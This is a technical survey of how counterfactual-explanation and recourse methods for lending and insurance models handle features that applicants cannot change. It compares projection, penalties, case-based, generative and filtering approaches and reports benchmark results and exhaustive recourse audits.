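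A simpler rule for one-way features is to cancel every step in the forbidden direction. This also guarantees the constraint, but it can make the suggested change larger than necessary. Suppose the search raises income from 4 to 6 when 5 would be enough. The simpler rule cancels the downward step needed to return to 5. The limit on the person applies to the total change, so the search can move down as long as it doesn't end up below the starting value, which the clipping rule above allows.

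In the loan example, the constraints nearly double the distance the applicant must move, but they produce changes the applicant can make. The score is $2A+I-U-L$, and the applicant needs 5 more points. An unconstrained search changes every feature in proportion to its weight. It adds 1.43 years of history, raises income by 0.71, and lowers card use and late payments by 0.71 each, for a straight-line distance of 1.89. With history masked and late payments unable to fall, the search changes income and card use together until income has risen by its limit of 2, then lowers card use alone until it has fallen by 3. The distance is then 3.61. Applying projection only after an unconstrained search would have kept just the small changes to income and card use, leaving the score at 4.43, short of the target.

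*ElliCE* uses both a mask for immutable features and, for the rest, projection onto the allowed range at each step. Its main purpose is to find suggestions that still work after a lender retrains its model. A suggestion that works on today's model may fail on another that fits the data almost equally well, so ElliCE searches for one that works on a whole family of near-equivalent models. This requirement pushes suggestions further from the applicant's current profile, and they must also satisfy the actionability constraints.

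The paper illustrates the effect with a 44-year-old German Credit applicant who asked for 10,127 marks over 48 months:

| | Original | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 44 | 54.06 | 44 |
| Credit amount (marks) | 10,127 | 7,584 | 7,073 |
| Duration (months) | 48 | 37.09 | 34.7 |
| Number of credits | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Telephone | none | none | registered |

Holding age fixed makes the other changes larger. The applicant has to cut both the loan amount and the duration by about a fifth more than before, and register a telephone. This example covers one applicant, and the paper does not report how often the constraints make a suggestion fail or how much distance they add on average. Under the action set of Kothari and colleagues, which fixes loan amount and duration, registering a telephone would be the only one of these changes still allowed.

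Gradient-based search also treats every feature as continuous, which is how it produced the suggested 0.29 of a credit. Counts and categories therefore need extra treatment. ElliCE represents categories as probabilities during the search and samples a definite category from them. Rounding a count after the search can undo the approval, so a careful implementation checks the prediction again.

Masks also work when a method explains a whole group at once. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, look for one direction of change shared by many people, with a separate positive multiplier for each person. Setting a feature's entry in the shared direction to zero keeps that feature unchanged for everyone. Because the multipliers are positive, the sign of an entry determines whether the feature rises or falls for the whole group. Range limits still have to be checked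 for each person, since an income rise that is feasible for one person may exceed the limit for another.

A gradient search with masks and limits respects all separable constraints, but it can't prove that a person has no recourse, because it may stop at a local optimum or run out of steps. As printed, ElliCE's algorithm returns its last point whether or not the models accept it, so the user has to run the classifier on the result before passing it on.

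### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Another way to discourage forbidden changes is to add a penalty to the quantity that the search minimises. This is easy to program, and it fits methods that already balance several goals. But the search can still return a forbidden change if that change reduces the other terms by more than the penalty adds.

Suppose that changing an immutable feature by $a$ improves the rest of the objective by $g$ per unit, and the penalty is $\lambda a^2$. The search minimises $-ga+\lambda a^2$, and the best value is

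$$a=\frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the violation, but no finite value eliminates it. With $g=2$ and $\lambda=10$, the search still adds 0.1 years of account history. At 2 points a year, that raises the loan applicant's score by 0.2 points. If the search stopped as soon as the score reached 8, removing the 0.1 years lowers the score to 7.8, and the applicant is refused.

A penalty on the absolute change, $\lambda|a|$, makes the change exactly zero once $\lambda$ exceeds $g$. But $g$ differs between people and changes during the search, so the required $\lambda$ isn't known in advance. Setting $\lambda$ very high to be safe can make the penalty outweigh the other terms and the search unstable.

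Furman and colleagues require the changed data to be at least as typical of approved cases as some threshold $\delta$, but they enforce this plausibility condition with a penalty that is positive below $\delta$ and zero above. The penalty has a weight of 10,000, compared with 100,000 for obtaining the desired class. The search can therefore return an implausible suggestion if it improves the other terms enough. That may be acceptable for plausibility, which is a matter of degree, but not for a constraint on an applicant's age.

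*RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) combines a penalty with a mask. It trains a neural network to rebuild a person's data in a form that the classifier would approve, and one of its penalties discourages changes to features that the user has frozen. The penalty can't guarantee that these features stay the same, because a rebuilt value is rarely identical to the original, so the method then copies the original values back over them. This step is the same operation as projection, except that the classifier's output on the merged data feeds back into training, so the network can learn to compensate by changing the other features. The mask can only freeze a feature or leave it free, so it can't allow a feature to rise but not fall.

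RealAC provides one of the few direct measurements of how freezing features affects counterfactuals. On Sangiovese, a synthetic dataset with 13 continuous features, freezing more features increased distance and reduced validity, though performance stayed high with up to six frozen. But the researchers chose the frozen features at random. In lending, the immutable features include past late payments, which often strongly influence the prediction, so freezing six immutable features could reduce performance far more than freezing six arbitrary ones.

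### Borrowing from real cases

A method can also look for people who already get the desired outcome and suggest that the applicant become more like them. WhatIf returns the people in the training data who meet this condition and are closest to the applicant. NICE starts from one of them and copies that person's values into the applicant's data one feature at a time, which tends to change fewer features. As published, neither method keeps immutable features fixed, but Fernandes Machado and Huang extended both to do so.

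Their version of WhatIf considers only people who match the applicant exactly on every immutable category, such as occupancy type, and within a tolerance (30% by default) on every immutable number, such as building age. The method then replaces those numbers with the applicant's own. Because the result is no longer a real person's record, the method checks that the prediction still meets the target. NICE uses the same matching to choose its starting case, then copies only changeable features.

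Exact matches become rare as the number of immutable features grows. Ten yes/no features that each split the population in half create 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 people would contain about one match per applicant, and that person may also have been refused. When the extended WhatIf finds no match, it uses the people who share the most immutable categories with the applicant. The resulting counterfactual could change an immutable category, which the matching was meant to prevent, because the paper describes overwriting immutable numbers but not categories. Overwriting the mismatched categories too would fix this, but it would move the counterfactual further from anyone in the data.

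Matching on fixed features also doesn't prevent a one-way feature from changing in the wrong direction. An approved person with the same age and birthplace as the applicant may hold a lower degree, so each candidate needs a separate check on its one-way features. The version of ElliCE that returns real cases does this by removing every training example outside the permitted ranges before it looks for the nearest one.

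Because these methods search only among people in the data, they are prone to missing recourse that exists, especially for applicants with unusual fixed features, and they can't prove that anyone lacks recourse.

Fernandes Machado and Huang tested the two extended methods on 1,000 policyholders from a synthetic set of driving records, alongside MOC, which evolves a population of candidates, and DiCE, which is designed to produce varied suggestions. The aim was to lower the number of claims a model predicts. A driver can change three of the nine features: rush-hour driving, sharp acceleration and sharp braking.

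| Method | Valid suggestions | Suggestions per person | Features changed | Reliable suggestions | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | 100% | 4.34 | 1.48 | 3.34% | 0.04 |
| NICE | 100% | 1.42 | 1.22 | 3.78% | 2.46 |
| MOC | 74% | 1.37 | 1.09 | 0.23% | 0.71 |
| DiCE | 100% | 5.15 | 1.60 | 2.98% | 2.32 |

All four methods kept the immutable features fixed, so the table doesn't show how that constraint affected the results. It does suggest that little variety is possible when few features can change, since even DiCE, the method designed for diversity, produced an average of 6.34 duplicates per person.

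### Sampling new cases

Generative methods learn what people's data look like and then produce new cases. MCCE, by Redelmeier and colleagues, keeps immutable features fixed as it samples. According to Arefeen and colleagues, it uses decision trees to learn how the changeable features vary with the immutable ones and with the model's decision, then draws many candidates and filters them.

MCCE would keep the loan applicant's three years of history and two late payments fixed, because it never samples them. It would draw an income typical of approved people with that record, then a level of card use typical of approved people with that record and income. These values would fit the applicant's record, whereas values copied from someone with a different history might not. But the trees learn from real cases, so if few people with two late payments get approved, there is little data to learn from.

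Fixing some features as inputs does not stop others from changing in the wrong direction. A sample can include a lower degree than the one the applicant holds, and the filter has to remove it. Sampling also can't prove that a person lacks recourse.

On Adult Income, Arefeen and colleagues found that MCCE's suggestions were valid for 98.0% of people and RealAC's for 98.1%, but MCCE's distance was less than a third of RealAC's. RealAC preserved the relationships between features better, scoring 0.84 against 0.64. These figures don't come from a comparison with constraints on and off, so the similar validity shows only that both approaches can succeed under constraints of this kind.

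### Generating first and filtering afterwards

Filtering works with any generator and any rule a computer can check, including rules that link several features. If the filter discards every suggestion that breaks a rule, no impossible suggestions get through. However, filtering reduces coverage, because the generator doesn't use the rules and so produces suggestions that are then discarded.

The insurance study shows how many suggestions filtering can remove, although its filter tests for reliability, not actionability. Fernandes Machado and Huang worry that a model may predict a lower risk just because it has seen few similar people. For each suggestion, they calculate an upper limit that actual outcomes should stay below about 80% of the time, and they call the suggestion reliable if this limit also meets the target. Fewer than 4% of each method's suggestions passed. NICE returned 1.42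 suggestions per person and 3.78% of them were reliable, so at most about 5% of people could have had any suggestions left after filtering.

The timing of the filter affects which suggestions a method can find. For NICE, MOC and DiCE, the researchers filtered the finished suggestions. For WhatIf, they removed unreliable candidates from the pool first and then picked the closest remaining ones. Filtering at the end leaves only suggestions from the few that the method returned, all of them close to the applicant, while filtering at the start lets the search continue further out until it reaches an acceptable one.

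Averaged over the four methods, suggestions that met the reliability constraint changed 2.69 features, compared with 1.40 for those chosen without it. They also lowered the predicted number of claims by 61%, compared with 26%. In this case the larger changes brought a larger predicted benefit, so distance alone may overstate how much a constraint burdens the person.

On a second dataset, of real flood insurance claims, no suggestion passed the reliability filter, so the researchers used a softer rule that chose the suggestions with the lowest upper limits. For one homeowner, the target was to bring predicted damage down to about 41% of the insured value, but the two chosen suggestions had upper limits of 52% and 45%. Like a penalty, the softer rule always produces a suggestion but doesn't guarantee that it will meet the target.

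One of those two suggestions also shows how much depends on the list of changeable features. The suggestion was for a homeowner with no basement to raise the building and add a finished basement. Both features were on the list, so the suggestion counts as actionable. A rule about which combinations make sense would have removed it, but the study had none.

None of these compromises is necessary when the action set is small enough. In the driving data, the rush-hour feature has four possible values and the other two changeable features have two each, so there are 16 combinations per driver. A program could run the model on all of them instantly. It would find the closest suggestion that meets the target, or prove that the driver has none, and could apply the reliability test at the same time. This approach becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since ten features with five options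 each allow almost ten million combinations.

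## Experiments that re-score existing methods under constraints

Most published comparisons of counterfactual methods don't account for whether a person could follow the suggestions. In August 2026, Luzio re-scored four methods after undoing every impossible change in their suggestions. Averaged over three datasets, each method lost more than half of its validity.

### What earlier comparisons measured

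In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) put 11 methods into one software library and ran them on the same models. They recorded validity, which they call the success rate, and separately counted how many immutable features the average suggestion changed. They treated only age, sex and race as immutable on Adult Income, and only age on Give Me Some Credit, so a suggestion to erase past late payments was not counted as a violation.

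With a single immutable feature, the violation count is also the share of suggestions that change the applicant's age. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, the figures include these:

| Method | Success rate | Suggestions that change age | Lowest possible success rate with age restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| DiCE | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 71% | 29% |
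| FACE (nearest-neighbour version) | 100% | 98% | 2% |

The last column is the first figure minus the second. The true success rate could be anywhere from that difference to 100%, because undoing a small change in age may not alter the decision. FACE has a perfect success rate in this benchmark, but its suggestions might work for as few as 2% of people at their actual age. Pawelczyk and colleagues list FACE as able to hold only yes/no features fixed, which may explain the result, since age is a number. They list DiCE and Growing Spheres (a method that samples points further and further from the applicant until one changes the decision) as able to hold features fixed, yet both changed some people's ages.

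Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, ran ten methods on 22 datasets but did not assess actionability. They argue that an explanation doesn't have to be actionable, that a dataset is a snapshot that doesn't show how a person's features can change over time, and that writing constraints by hand is laborious and error-prone. They also argue that a method either lets the user impose constraints or doesn't, which leaves little to measure. Luzio's results count against this last argument, because all four methods went through the same filter and their validity afterwards ranged from 9% to 89%.

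Mazzine and Martens tested a weaker requirement, that the changed data be realistic. A suggestion fails if it puts a person in two mutually exclusive categories or moves a number outside the range found in the data. A suggestion that a 40-year-old become 35 would still pass. Even this requirement made a large difference on the five datasets that mix numbers and categories, which include German Credit, Taiwan Credit Default and Adult Income. Without it, DiCE found a counterfactual for 89.6% of people, and SEDC, which replaces a person's values with typical ones, found one for 86.3%. When only realistic counterfactuals counted, the gradient-based method CADEX came first with 59.7%, and SEDC came second with 11.4%.

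The practice has changed little since. In *CEL* (July 2026), Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. Their software stores which features can change and within what bounds, but the benchmark scores validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility. Most of the methods that explain one person's decision at a time reached perfect validity, so that measure barely separates them. Measures of actionability exist, as the DFKI list shows.

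In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) study what happens when people carry out a suggestion imperfectly, for example when someone who planned to earn 1,000 dollars more earns only 990 more. Their method, ROSE, looks for a series of steps that leads to approval despite such errors. In an appendix, they explain that they treated every feature as actionable, including sex and age, because their focus was robustness. Yet in the main text they describe ROSE's suggestions as guaranteed to be actionable, on the grounds that the method can restrict which features it changes. On Adult Income, ROSE reached 100% validity and changed barely more than one feature per person. If the only feature changed is one the person can't change, undoing that change returns them to their original profile.

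### One filter for four methods

Luzio trained XGBoost models, tree ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each model had 300 trees with a maximum depth of four. The results come from 20 repeated cross-validation splits, which are different divisions of the data into training and test sets. Many studies use only five splits, but then even a method that performs better on every split cannot get a p-value below 0.0625 on the usual two-sided test, so the difference cannot be significant at the 5% level.

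Two of the four methods base their suggestions on people in the data. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) copies values from the most similar correctly accepted person into the applicant's profile, stopping as soon as the decision changes. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) links similar people into a network and suggests an accepted person whom the applicant can reach by a short route through well-populated regions of the data.

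Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) introduce Feature Tweaking in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*. For each tree that predicts refusal, the method finds the paths that lead to approval. For each path, it moves the applicant's features just past the thresholds on it. It then keeps the smallest of these changes that makes the whole ensemble predict approval. A change that flips one tree's prediction may not change the others, so the method sometimes finds no change that works.

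The fourth method, COACH, is Luzio's own. Each of the 300 trees contributes one number to the applicant's score. COACH compares the applicant with an accepted person and ignores every tree in which both reach the same leaf, since those trees add nothing to the difference between their scores. It assigns each remaining tree to the feature where their paths first split, then adds up the differences for each feature. The resulting table lists the suggested changes and accounts for the whole gap between the two scores. Over 2,060 queries, the totals matched the model's figures up to rounding error.

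This accounting is exact for the full difference between the two people, but it can mislead someone who can make only some of the changes. The home equity applicant described earlier, whom the model scored at 0.151, needed about 1.73 more points on the model's internal scale to reach the threshold. Lowering the revolving balance alone adds only 1.11 points, although the table lists its contribution as 2.26. The trees test combinations of features, so part of the 2.26 depends on also having the comparator's older accounts.

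For the constrained test, Luzio labelled each feature as mutable, increase-only, decrease-only or immutable. Age, protected attributes and settled history were immutable. Luzio then projected every suggestion onto these constraints and ran the model again. This stage excluded two further datasets, on Polish bankruptcies, because Luzio had no defensible labels for their 64 accounting ratios.

| Method | HELOC | Taiwan Credit Default | Adult Income | Mean |
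|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Any change allowed* | | | | |
| COACH | 0.967 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| NICE | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| FACE | 0.922 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Feature Tweaking | 0.782 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| *Feasible changes only* | | | | |
| COACH, constraint-aware | 0.648 | 0.315 | 0.752 | 0.572 |
| COACH, filtered | 0.547 | 0.087 | 0.708 | 0.447 |
| NICE, filtered | 0.372 | 0.115 | 0.740 | 0.409 |
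| FACE, filtered | 0.343 | 0.187 | 0.767 | 0.432 |
| Feature Tweaking, filtered | 0.208 | 0.090 | 0.893 | 0.397 |

Under the filter, NICE's score falls from 0.978 to 0.372 on HELOC, from 1.000 to 0.115 on Taiwan and from 1.000 to 0.740 on Adult. The unconstrained scores, in the upper half of the table, do not predict these drops. Almost every method scores 1.000 on both Taiwan and Adult without the filter, but with it the best method on Taiwan scores far lower than the worst method on Adult.

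With the constraints applied, NICE drops from first to third on average, but Feature Tweaking still comes last. Luzio therefore overstates the change in concluding that the constraints reverse the ranking of the methods. The new order may also be unreliable, because the four averages under the same filter lie within 0.05 of each other and the table gives no confidence intervals.

### Choosing a comparator with feasibility in view

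The two constrained versions of COACH differ in when they take the labels into account. The filtered version picks a comparator as if anything could change, then removes the impossible changes. The constraint-aware version also removes them at the end, but it first steers the choice towards comparators whom the applicant could plausibly come to resemble. For an applicant $x$ and a candidate $c$, it calculates

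$$w=\frac{\sum_{j\in F}|c_j-x_j|/s_j}{\sum_{j}|c_j-x_j|/s_j}$$

where $F$ is the set of features whose move the labels permit and $s_j$ is the scale of feature $j$. The weight $w$ is the permitted share of the total change. It is 1 if the applicant could make every change and 0 if they could make none. COACH multiplies its usual ranking score by $w$, so a comparator who differs from the applicant mainly in age drops to the bottom of the list.

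Take the loan applicant from the earlier example, with three years of history, an income of 4, card use of 5 and two late payments. The lender approves at 8. Here are four accepted people whom COACH might choose as the comparator, with every scale set to 1:

| Comparator | History | Income | Card use | Late payments | Weight $w$ | Applicant's score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
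| P | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 6, refused |
| Q | 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 9, approved |
| R | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 6, refused |
| S | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.63 | 8, approved |

The weight correctly ranks Q above P. Q differs from the applicant mostly in income and card use, which the applicant can change, while P has twice as long a history. But the weight also wrongly ranks R above S. R has only one more year of history than the applicant, but R's lower card use is not enough without that year. S has three more years of history, which the applicant can't copy, and no card debt, which they can. The weight measures how far the features move, not how much each move affects the decision.

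In Luzio's experiment, choosing with this weight raised mean validity from 0.447 to 0.572. Most of the gain came from Taiwan, where validity rose by 0.23, compared with 0.10 on HELOC and 0.04 on Adult. Both versions used the same model, labels and pool of comparators, and the filtered version failed only because it selected the wrong person before taking the labels into account. Luzio attributes the losses to how researchers evaluate methods rather than to any particular algorithm, since the losses occur with every method. The evaluation does hide the losses, but they are partly caused by algorithms that search without applying the constraints.

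A better rule would project each candidate first, run the model on the result, and choose only among the candidates that still lead to approval. This would find S as well as Q, but would require one extra run of the model per candidate. Luzio recommends a similar approach for future work, searching for feasible comparators instead of penalizing infeasible ones, and says nobody should deploy a method that scores 0.572.

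The comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only COACH got a constraint-aware version. Luzio explains that the approach needs a retrieval step to modify. But NICE and FACE both retrieve people from the data, and Fernandes Machado and Huang have since restricted NICE's own search to feasible changes. FACE has had a place for constraints from the start. Poyiadzi and colleagues let the user remove any link in the network that represents an impossible move, and they call such knowledge essential if the counterfactual is to be useful. If every link keeps birthplace fixed and never lowers education, the whole route does too. (They demonstrated FACE only on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where no such constraints arise.)

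Feature Tweaking can also apply constraints earlier, during its search. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) splits the method into three steps: list the leaves that lead to approval, find the smallest change that reaches each one, and keep the smallest that changes the ensemble's decision. The second step can exclude impossible changes, and the method would then move on to the next leaf instead of returning a suggestion that the filter later invalidates. This experiment doesn't show how the three other methods would compare with COACH if they also used the labels during the search.

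### Do sparse suggestions break most?

Luzio attributes the differences between methods to the number of features their suggestions change. If a suggestion changes only two or three features and one of those changes is impossible, the rest are rarely enough to alter the decision, whereas a suggestion that changes many features can lose several and still work. If this is right, conventional benchmarks reward sparsity even though it makes suggestions fragile. The main evidence is that COACH keeps 58% of its validity under the constraints, compared with 44% for FACE and 41% for NICE.

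The 58% belongs to the constraint-aware version. Dividing each method's filtered mean by its unconstrained mean gives a fairer comparison:

| Method | Share of validity kept under the same filter |
|---|---|
| COACH | 45% |
| FACE | 44% |
| Feature Tweaking | 43% |
| NICE | 41% |

Most of COACH's apparent advantage therefore comes from choosing with access to the labels. Its remaining lead over NICE is four percentage points and depends on one dataset, HELOC. Filtered COACH is well ahead there, but it has the lowest score of the four on both Taiwan and Adult. Without HELOC, it would also have the lowest average.

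The individual datasets also give the explanation mixed support. On HELOC, COACH changes 58% of the features (about thirteen) and NICE changes 14% (about three), and COACH holds up better, as the explanation predicts. On Taiwan the gap is even wider, 52% against 7%, but NICE holds up slightly better. Feature Tweaking's results are also mixed. It follows one path through one tree, and in these models a path contains at most four tests, so it can change at most four features. It does worst on HELOC, but on Adult its 0.893 beats every other method, including the constraint-aware version of COACH.

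These results make sense if a suggestion can survive the filter either by avoiding immutable features or by including more improvement than it needs, so that enough remains after the impossible changes are removed. If a third of all features were immutable and methods picked features at random, a suggestion with two changes would avoid the immutable ones 44% of the time, and one with thirteen changes would avoid them less than 1% of the time. Broad suggestions are therefore less likely than sparse ones to pass the filter unchanged, so they depend on having improvement to spare.

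The experiment can't separate the effect of surplus from the effect of breadth, because it compares narrow suggestions that have little surplus with broad suggestions that have more. NICE stops copying values as soon as the decision changes, so its suggestions tend to end up only just over the threshold. Undoing its last change always brings back the refusal, because the version before that change was still refused. Feature Tweaking likewise moves each feature only just past a threshold. COACH, however, requires its comparator to clear the decision threshold by a margin.

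Luzio measured slack in another way, by testing what happens when applicants follow only the rows of a COACH table with the most impact. With three rows, between 70% and 100% of suggestions still worked, depending on the dataset, and with eight rows, at least 97% did. But this test drops the least important changes, and a mutability filter may drop the most important ones because it removes any change that is impossible. On the Taiwan dataset, filtered COACH changes half the features and still almost always fails.

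A cleaner test would keep the comparator the same and vary only the number of changes. Two of the four versions of NICE, the method from Brughmans and colleagues, allow this. The simplest returns all the values of the nearest accepted person, and another copies as few of that same person's values as it can. If changing more features protects a suggestion, the simplest version should keep more of its validity after projection. A second test could let NICE continue copying values until it passes the threshold by a set margin, which would show how much of the protection comes from the margin alone.

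### Why Taiwan falls so much further than Adult

The filter removes whatever the labels forbid, so its effect depends on how much the decision relies on forbidden features. In the Taiwan data, past missed payments are an obvious predictor of whether a customer will miss the next one, but Luzio's labels treat past payments as immutable. Ustun and colleagues, using a different type of model, had also traced missing recourse in these data to a record of past default. Payment history is likely to account for much of the difference the methods find between refused and accepted customers, and the filter removes it.

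Differences in who is refused probably add to this. About 22% of the Taiwan customers defaulted, according to CEL, while HELOC is split almost evenly between the two outcomes. A model that refuses only people who are more likely than not to default will refuse relatively few Taiwan customers, and most of those will show strong signs of default risk. On HELOC, more of the refused applicants may be close to the threshold, where a modest improvement in a changeable feature is enough to reverse the decision.

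HELOC falls between the other two datasets. Applicants can't change their account ages or past delinquencies, but they can change the share of their revolving credit in use. In the example above, that share accounted for more than four fifths of the gap between the refused applicant and the comparator.

On Adult, the labels leave more features open to change, since the dataset includes work and education. The scores may also be high because the labels are too lenient about what people can change. Luzio's article lists the kinds of features treated as immutable but doesn't give the label of each feature, including marital status. If Luzio treated marital status as changeable, some of the suggestions counted as feasible may be to get married.

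The results differ so much between the three datasets that their average doesn't describe any of them. A lender whose model relied on payment history could expect results closer to the Taiwan figures, whichever method it used.

### What the losses can and cannot establish

A person may still have recourse when projection fails. On the Taiwan data, the filtered version of COACH succeeded for 8.7% of refused customers and the constraint-aware version for 31.5%, so at least 22.8% of refused customers had a feasible route that the filtered version missed.

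The successes are more informative than the failures because each one is a route to approval, provided that the remaining changes make sense together. The best score on each dataset is therefore a lower bound on the share of people with recourse under Luzio's labels: 64.8% on HELOC, 31.5% on Taiwan and 89.3% on Adult. The real shares may be higher, since one method can succeed for people where another fails. Only exhaustive audits, such as those of Kothari and colleagues, can establish how many of the others have no route.

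Luzio's claim that the losses are lower bounds depends on the assumption that stricter labels, by forbidding more changes, would make more suggestions fail. This is probably right on average, but it isn't guaranteed, because methods that copy another person's values can copy bad ones too. Suppose COACH suggests that the loan applicant clear their cards and, because the comparator earns less, accept a drop in income from 4 to 3. If income is labelled as freely changeable, the projected score is 7 and the lender refuses. Under the stricter label that income can only rise, the filter restores it to 4, the score becomes 8 and the lender approves.

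The argument is safer when it is about the share of people without recourse, which stricter labels can never lower, but the experiment doesn't measure that share.

The labels may also be too strict in places. Luzio forbids a rise in the average age of accounts, which Kothari and colleagues allow. Accounts age without the applicant doing anything, and the HELOC example requires an increase of 36 months. Whether that counts as recourse depends on how long a suggestion may take, which a label of "mutable" or "immutable" doesn't specify. If three years is an acceptable wait, some of the loss on HELOC disappears.

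## Exhaustive audits of credit models

In Luzio's experiment, the most successful method still failed for 35% of refused HELOC applicants. Kothari and colleagues can tell whether such applicants have any route to approval by checking every feasible change a person could make. They call this task *recourse verification*. Most methods instead look for the easiest change that works.

### Building the reachable set

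The auditor first lists every combination of feature values the person can reach, without using the model. To build this list, a solver finds the smallest action that satisfies all the constraints. The auditor records the resulting feature values, excludes that action and solves again. The list is complete when the solver proves that no actions remain.

Each step is an integer program like that of Ustun and colleagues, except that it contains no classifier and can include rules that link features. Under one such rule, a person who adds two years of account history also gets two years older.

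The loan applicant from the earlier example can reach 18 combinations of income and card use. No rule connects the two features, so the auditor can list the three incomes and the six levels of card use separately and then combine them. Kothari and colleagues generalize this method by splitting the features into the smallest groups with no constraints between them, building a reachable set for each group, and taking every combination across the sets. A group with only one feature doesn't need a solver.

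Such lists can stay short because many combinations of column values are impossible. In the Give Me Some Credit data, five yes/no columns record whether card use is at least 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the limit. Only six of their 32 combinations make sense, since nobody can use at least 50% of their limit and less than 20%. Three income columns likewise allow only four levels. Even if the other changeable columns could move freely, no applicant could reach more than 432 combinations.

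The reachable set depends on the person and the constraints, so an auditor can build it once and use it to test any number of models.

### Yes, no or undecided

The auditor then runs the model on the points in the set. If the model approves any of them, the answer is yes. If it rejects them all, the answer is no if the set is complete and undecided otherwise.

At a threshold of 8, the loan applicant needs changes of at least five units in total. The solver finds small changes first, so a list that stopped at four units would contain no approved point. The case would be undecided, and the auditor would have to extend the list to find one. Auditors could therefore save time by building a short list for everyone and completing it only for the undecided cases.

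The earlier guarantee, based on a model's error rate among repayers, can make even this unnecessary. Suppose 30 of the 200 repayers in a dataset have feature values within an applicant's reachable set. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 30 of the 200 must approve at least one of those 30, so the auditor needs only the model's error rate. The guarantee helps least with the people most at risk, because someone with few options will have few repayers within reach.

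### How many refused applicants have no route

Kothari and colleagues audited models on HELOC, German Credit and 120,268 people from Give Me Some Credit. They converted the features into yes/no answers and whole numbers, then trained logistic regression (a linear model), XGBoost, and random forests (which combine many separately trained trees) on each dataset. They built reachable sets for everyone, so they knew which refused people had recourse and could check other methods against those results.

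One of those methods was DiCE, which can enforce some separable constraints but no rules that link features. All figures in the table are percentages of the people each model refused:

| Dataset | Model | Fixed prediction | DiCE: possible suggestion | DiCE: impossible suggestion | DiCE: nothing, though a route exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 22.2 | 23.2 | 34.4 | 21.0 |
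| HELOC | XGBoost | 22.3 | 15.2 | 42.1 | 21.1 |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.3 | 19.8 | 29.5 | 19.8 |
| German | Logistic regression | 7.4 | 75.5 | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| German | XGBoost | 7.1 | 70.2 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| German | Random forest | 28.6 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6 | 45.1 | 34.6 | 4.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5 | 43.8 | 34.7 | 5.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2 | 40.0 | 57.7 | 2.3 |

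The share of refused people with fixed predictions ranges from 0.2% to 31.3%, and both extremes come from random forests. On Give Me Some Credit, 16.5% of the people refused under XGBoost have no way to get approved, compared with almost none under the random forest, even though each person has the same options under both models. The people affected can also differ greatly between models that perform equally well, so whether an applicant has any way to get approved may depend on which algorithm the lender chose. On HELOC, fixed predictions occur among people with both small and large reachable sets, so having many options does not rule out a fixed prediction.

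Lenders can also have difficulty discovering a fixed refusal. They see repayment only from the people they approve, so applicants who can never get approved never produce the data that might show the model was wrong about them.

### Impossible suggestions and missed ones

DiCE gave between 16.6% and 57.7% of refused people loopholes, which are suggestions that break the constraints. Kothari and colleagues also tested Ustun and colleagues' integer program on the logistic regressions. Its loophole rates were 41.1% on HELOC, 2.2% on German Credit and 40.7% on Give Me Some Credit.

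With XGBoost on HELOC, DiCE gave most of its impossible suggestions to refused applicants who did have recourse. Of all refused applicants, 22.3% had fixed predictions and therefore no recourse. DiCE correctly returned nothing for 21.6%, so at most 0.7% had no recourse and received an impossible suggestion. At least 41.4% had recourse but received an impossible suggestion. DiCE gave a possible suggestion to only about one in five of the 77.7% who had recourse.

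DiCE's "no counterfactuals found" message appeared for 42.7% of refused applicants in this test, and about half of them had recourse.

On HELOC, by contrast, the integer program always found recourse when it existed, but it also gave suggestions to 8.1% of refused applicants even though no change open to them could alter their predictions. No answer would have served these applicants better, because a suggestion hides the fact that they cannot get approved under the model.

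Loophole rates also depend on how researchers encode the data. Every linking rule for Give Me Some Credit concerns a set of yes/no columns that represent different levels of one quantity, such as income. For example, a suggestion counts as a loophole if it moves card use below 10% but leaves the "at least 50%" column marked yes. If card use were a single number, this contradiction could not arise, and the integer program could enforce the limits one feature at a time. All of the integer program's loopholes on this dataset therefore come from the encoding. They are still failures, because the model approved a combination that cannot exist and might reject the nearest one that can. But a contradictory suggestion to use less credit is easier to repair than a suggestion to get younger, and the loophole rate counts both equally.

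Inspection by eye won't catch all of these errors. With XGBoost on the HELOC dataset, about 27% of people received a suggestion that changed five or more features. Kothari and colleagues recommend using the same solver to check whether any permitted action leads from the person's features to those in the finished suggestion. This check detects loopholes but not blindspots.

### What monotonicity adds on HELOC

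An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time to measure its effect. Kothari and colleagues ran one on HELOC with three action sets, each stricter than the last. The results below are for logistic regression. The first two rows come from the integer program, which is exact for linear models with separable constraints, and the last row comes from the reachable sets:

| Constraints enforced | No action exists under them | Suggestion breaks the full constraints | Suggestion is possible |
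|---|---|---|---|
| Immutability and whole numbers | 0.1% | 95.5% | 4.4% |
| The same, plus monotonicity | 14.1% | 41.1% | 44.8% |
| The same, plus rules that link features | 22.2% | 0.0% | 77.8% |

The action set fixes account history and past delinquencies, but immutability alone leaves almost no one without recourse. Applicants can still compensate by changing other features, as long as those can move in either direction. Monotonicity accounts for 14.0 of the 22.2 percentage points, and the linking rules account for the remaining 8.1.

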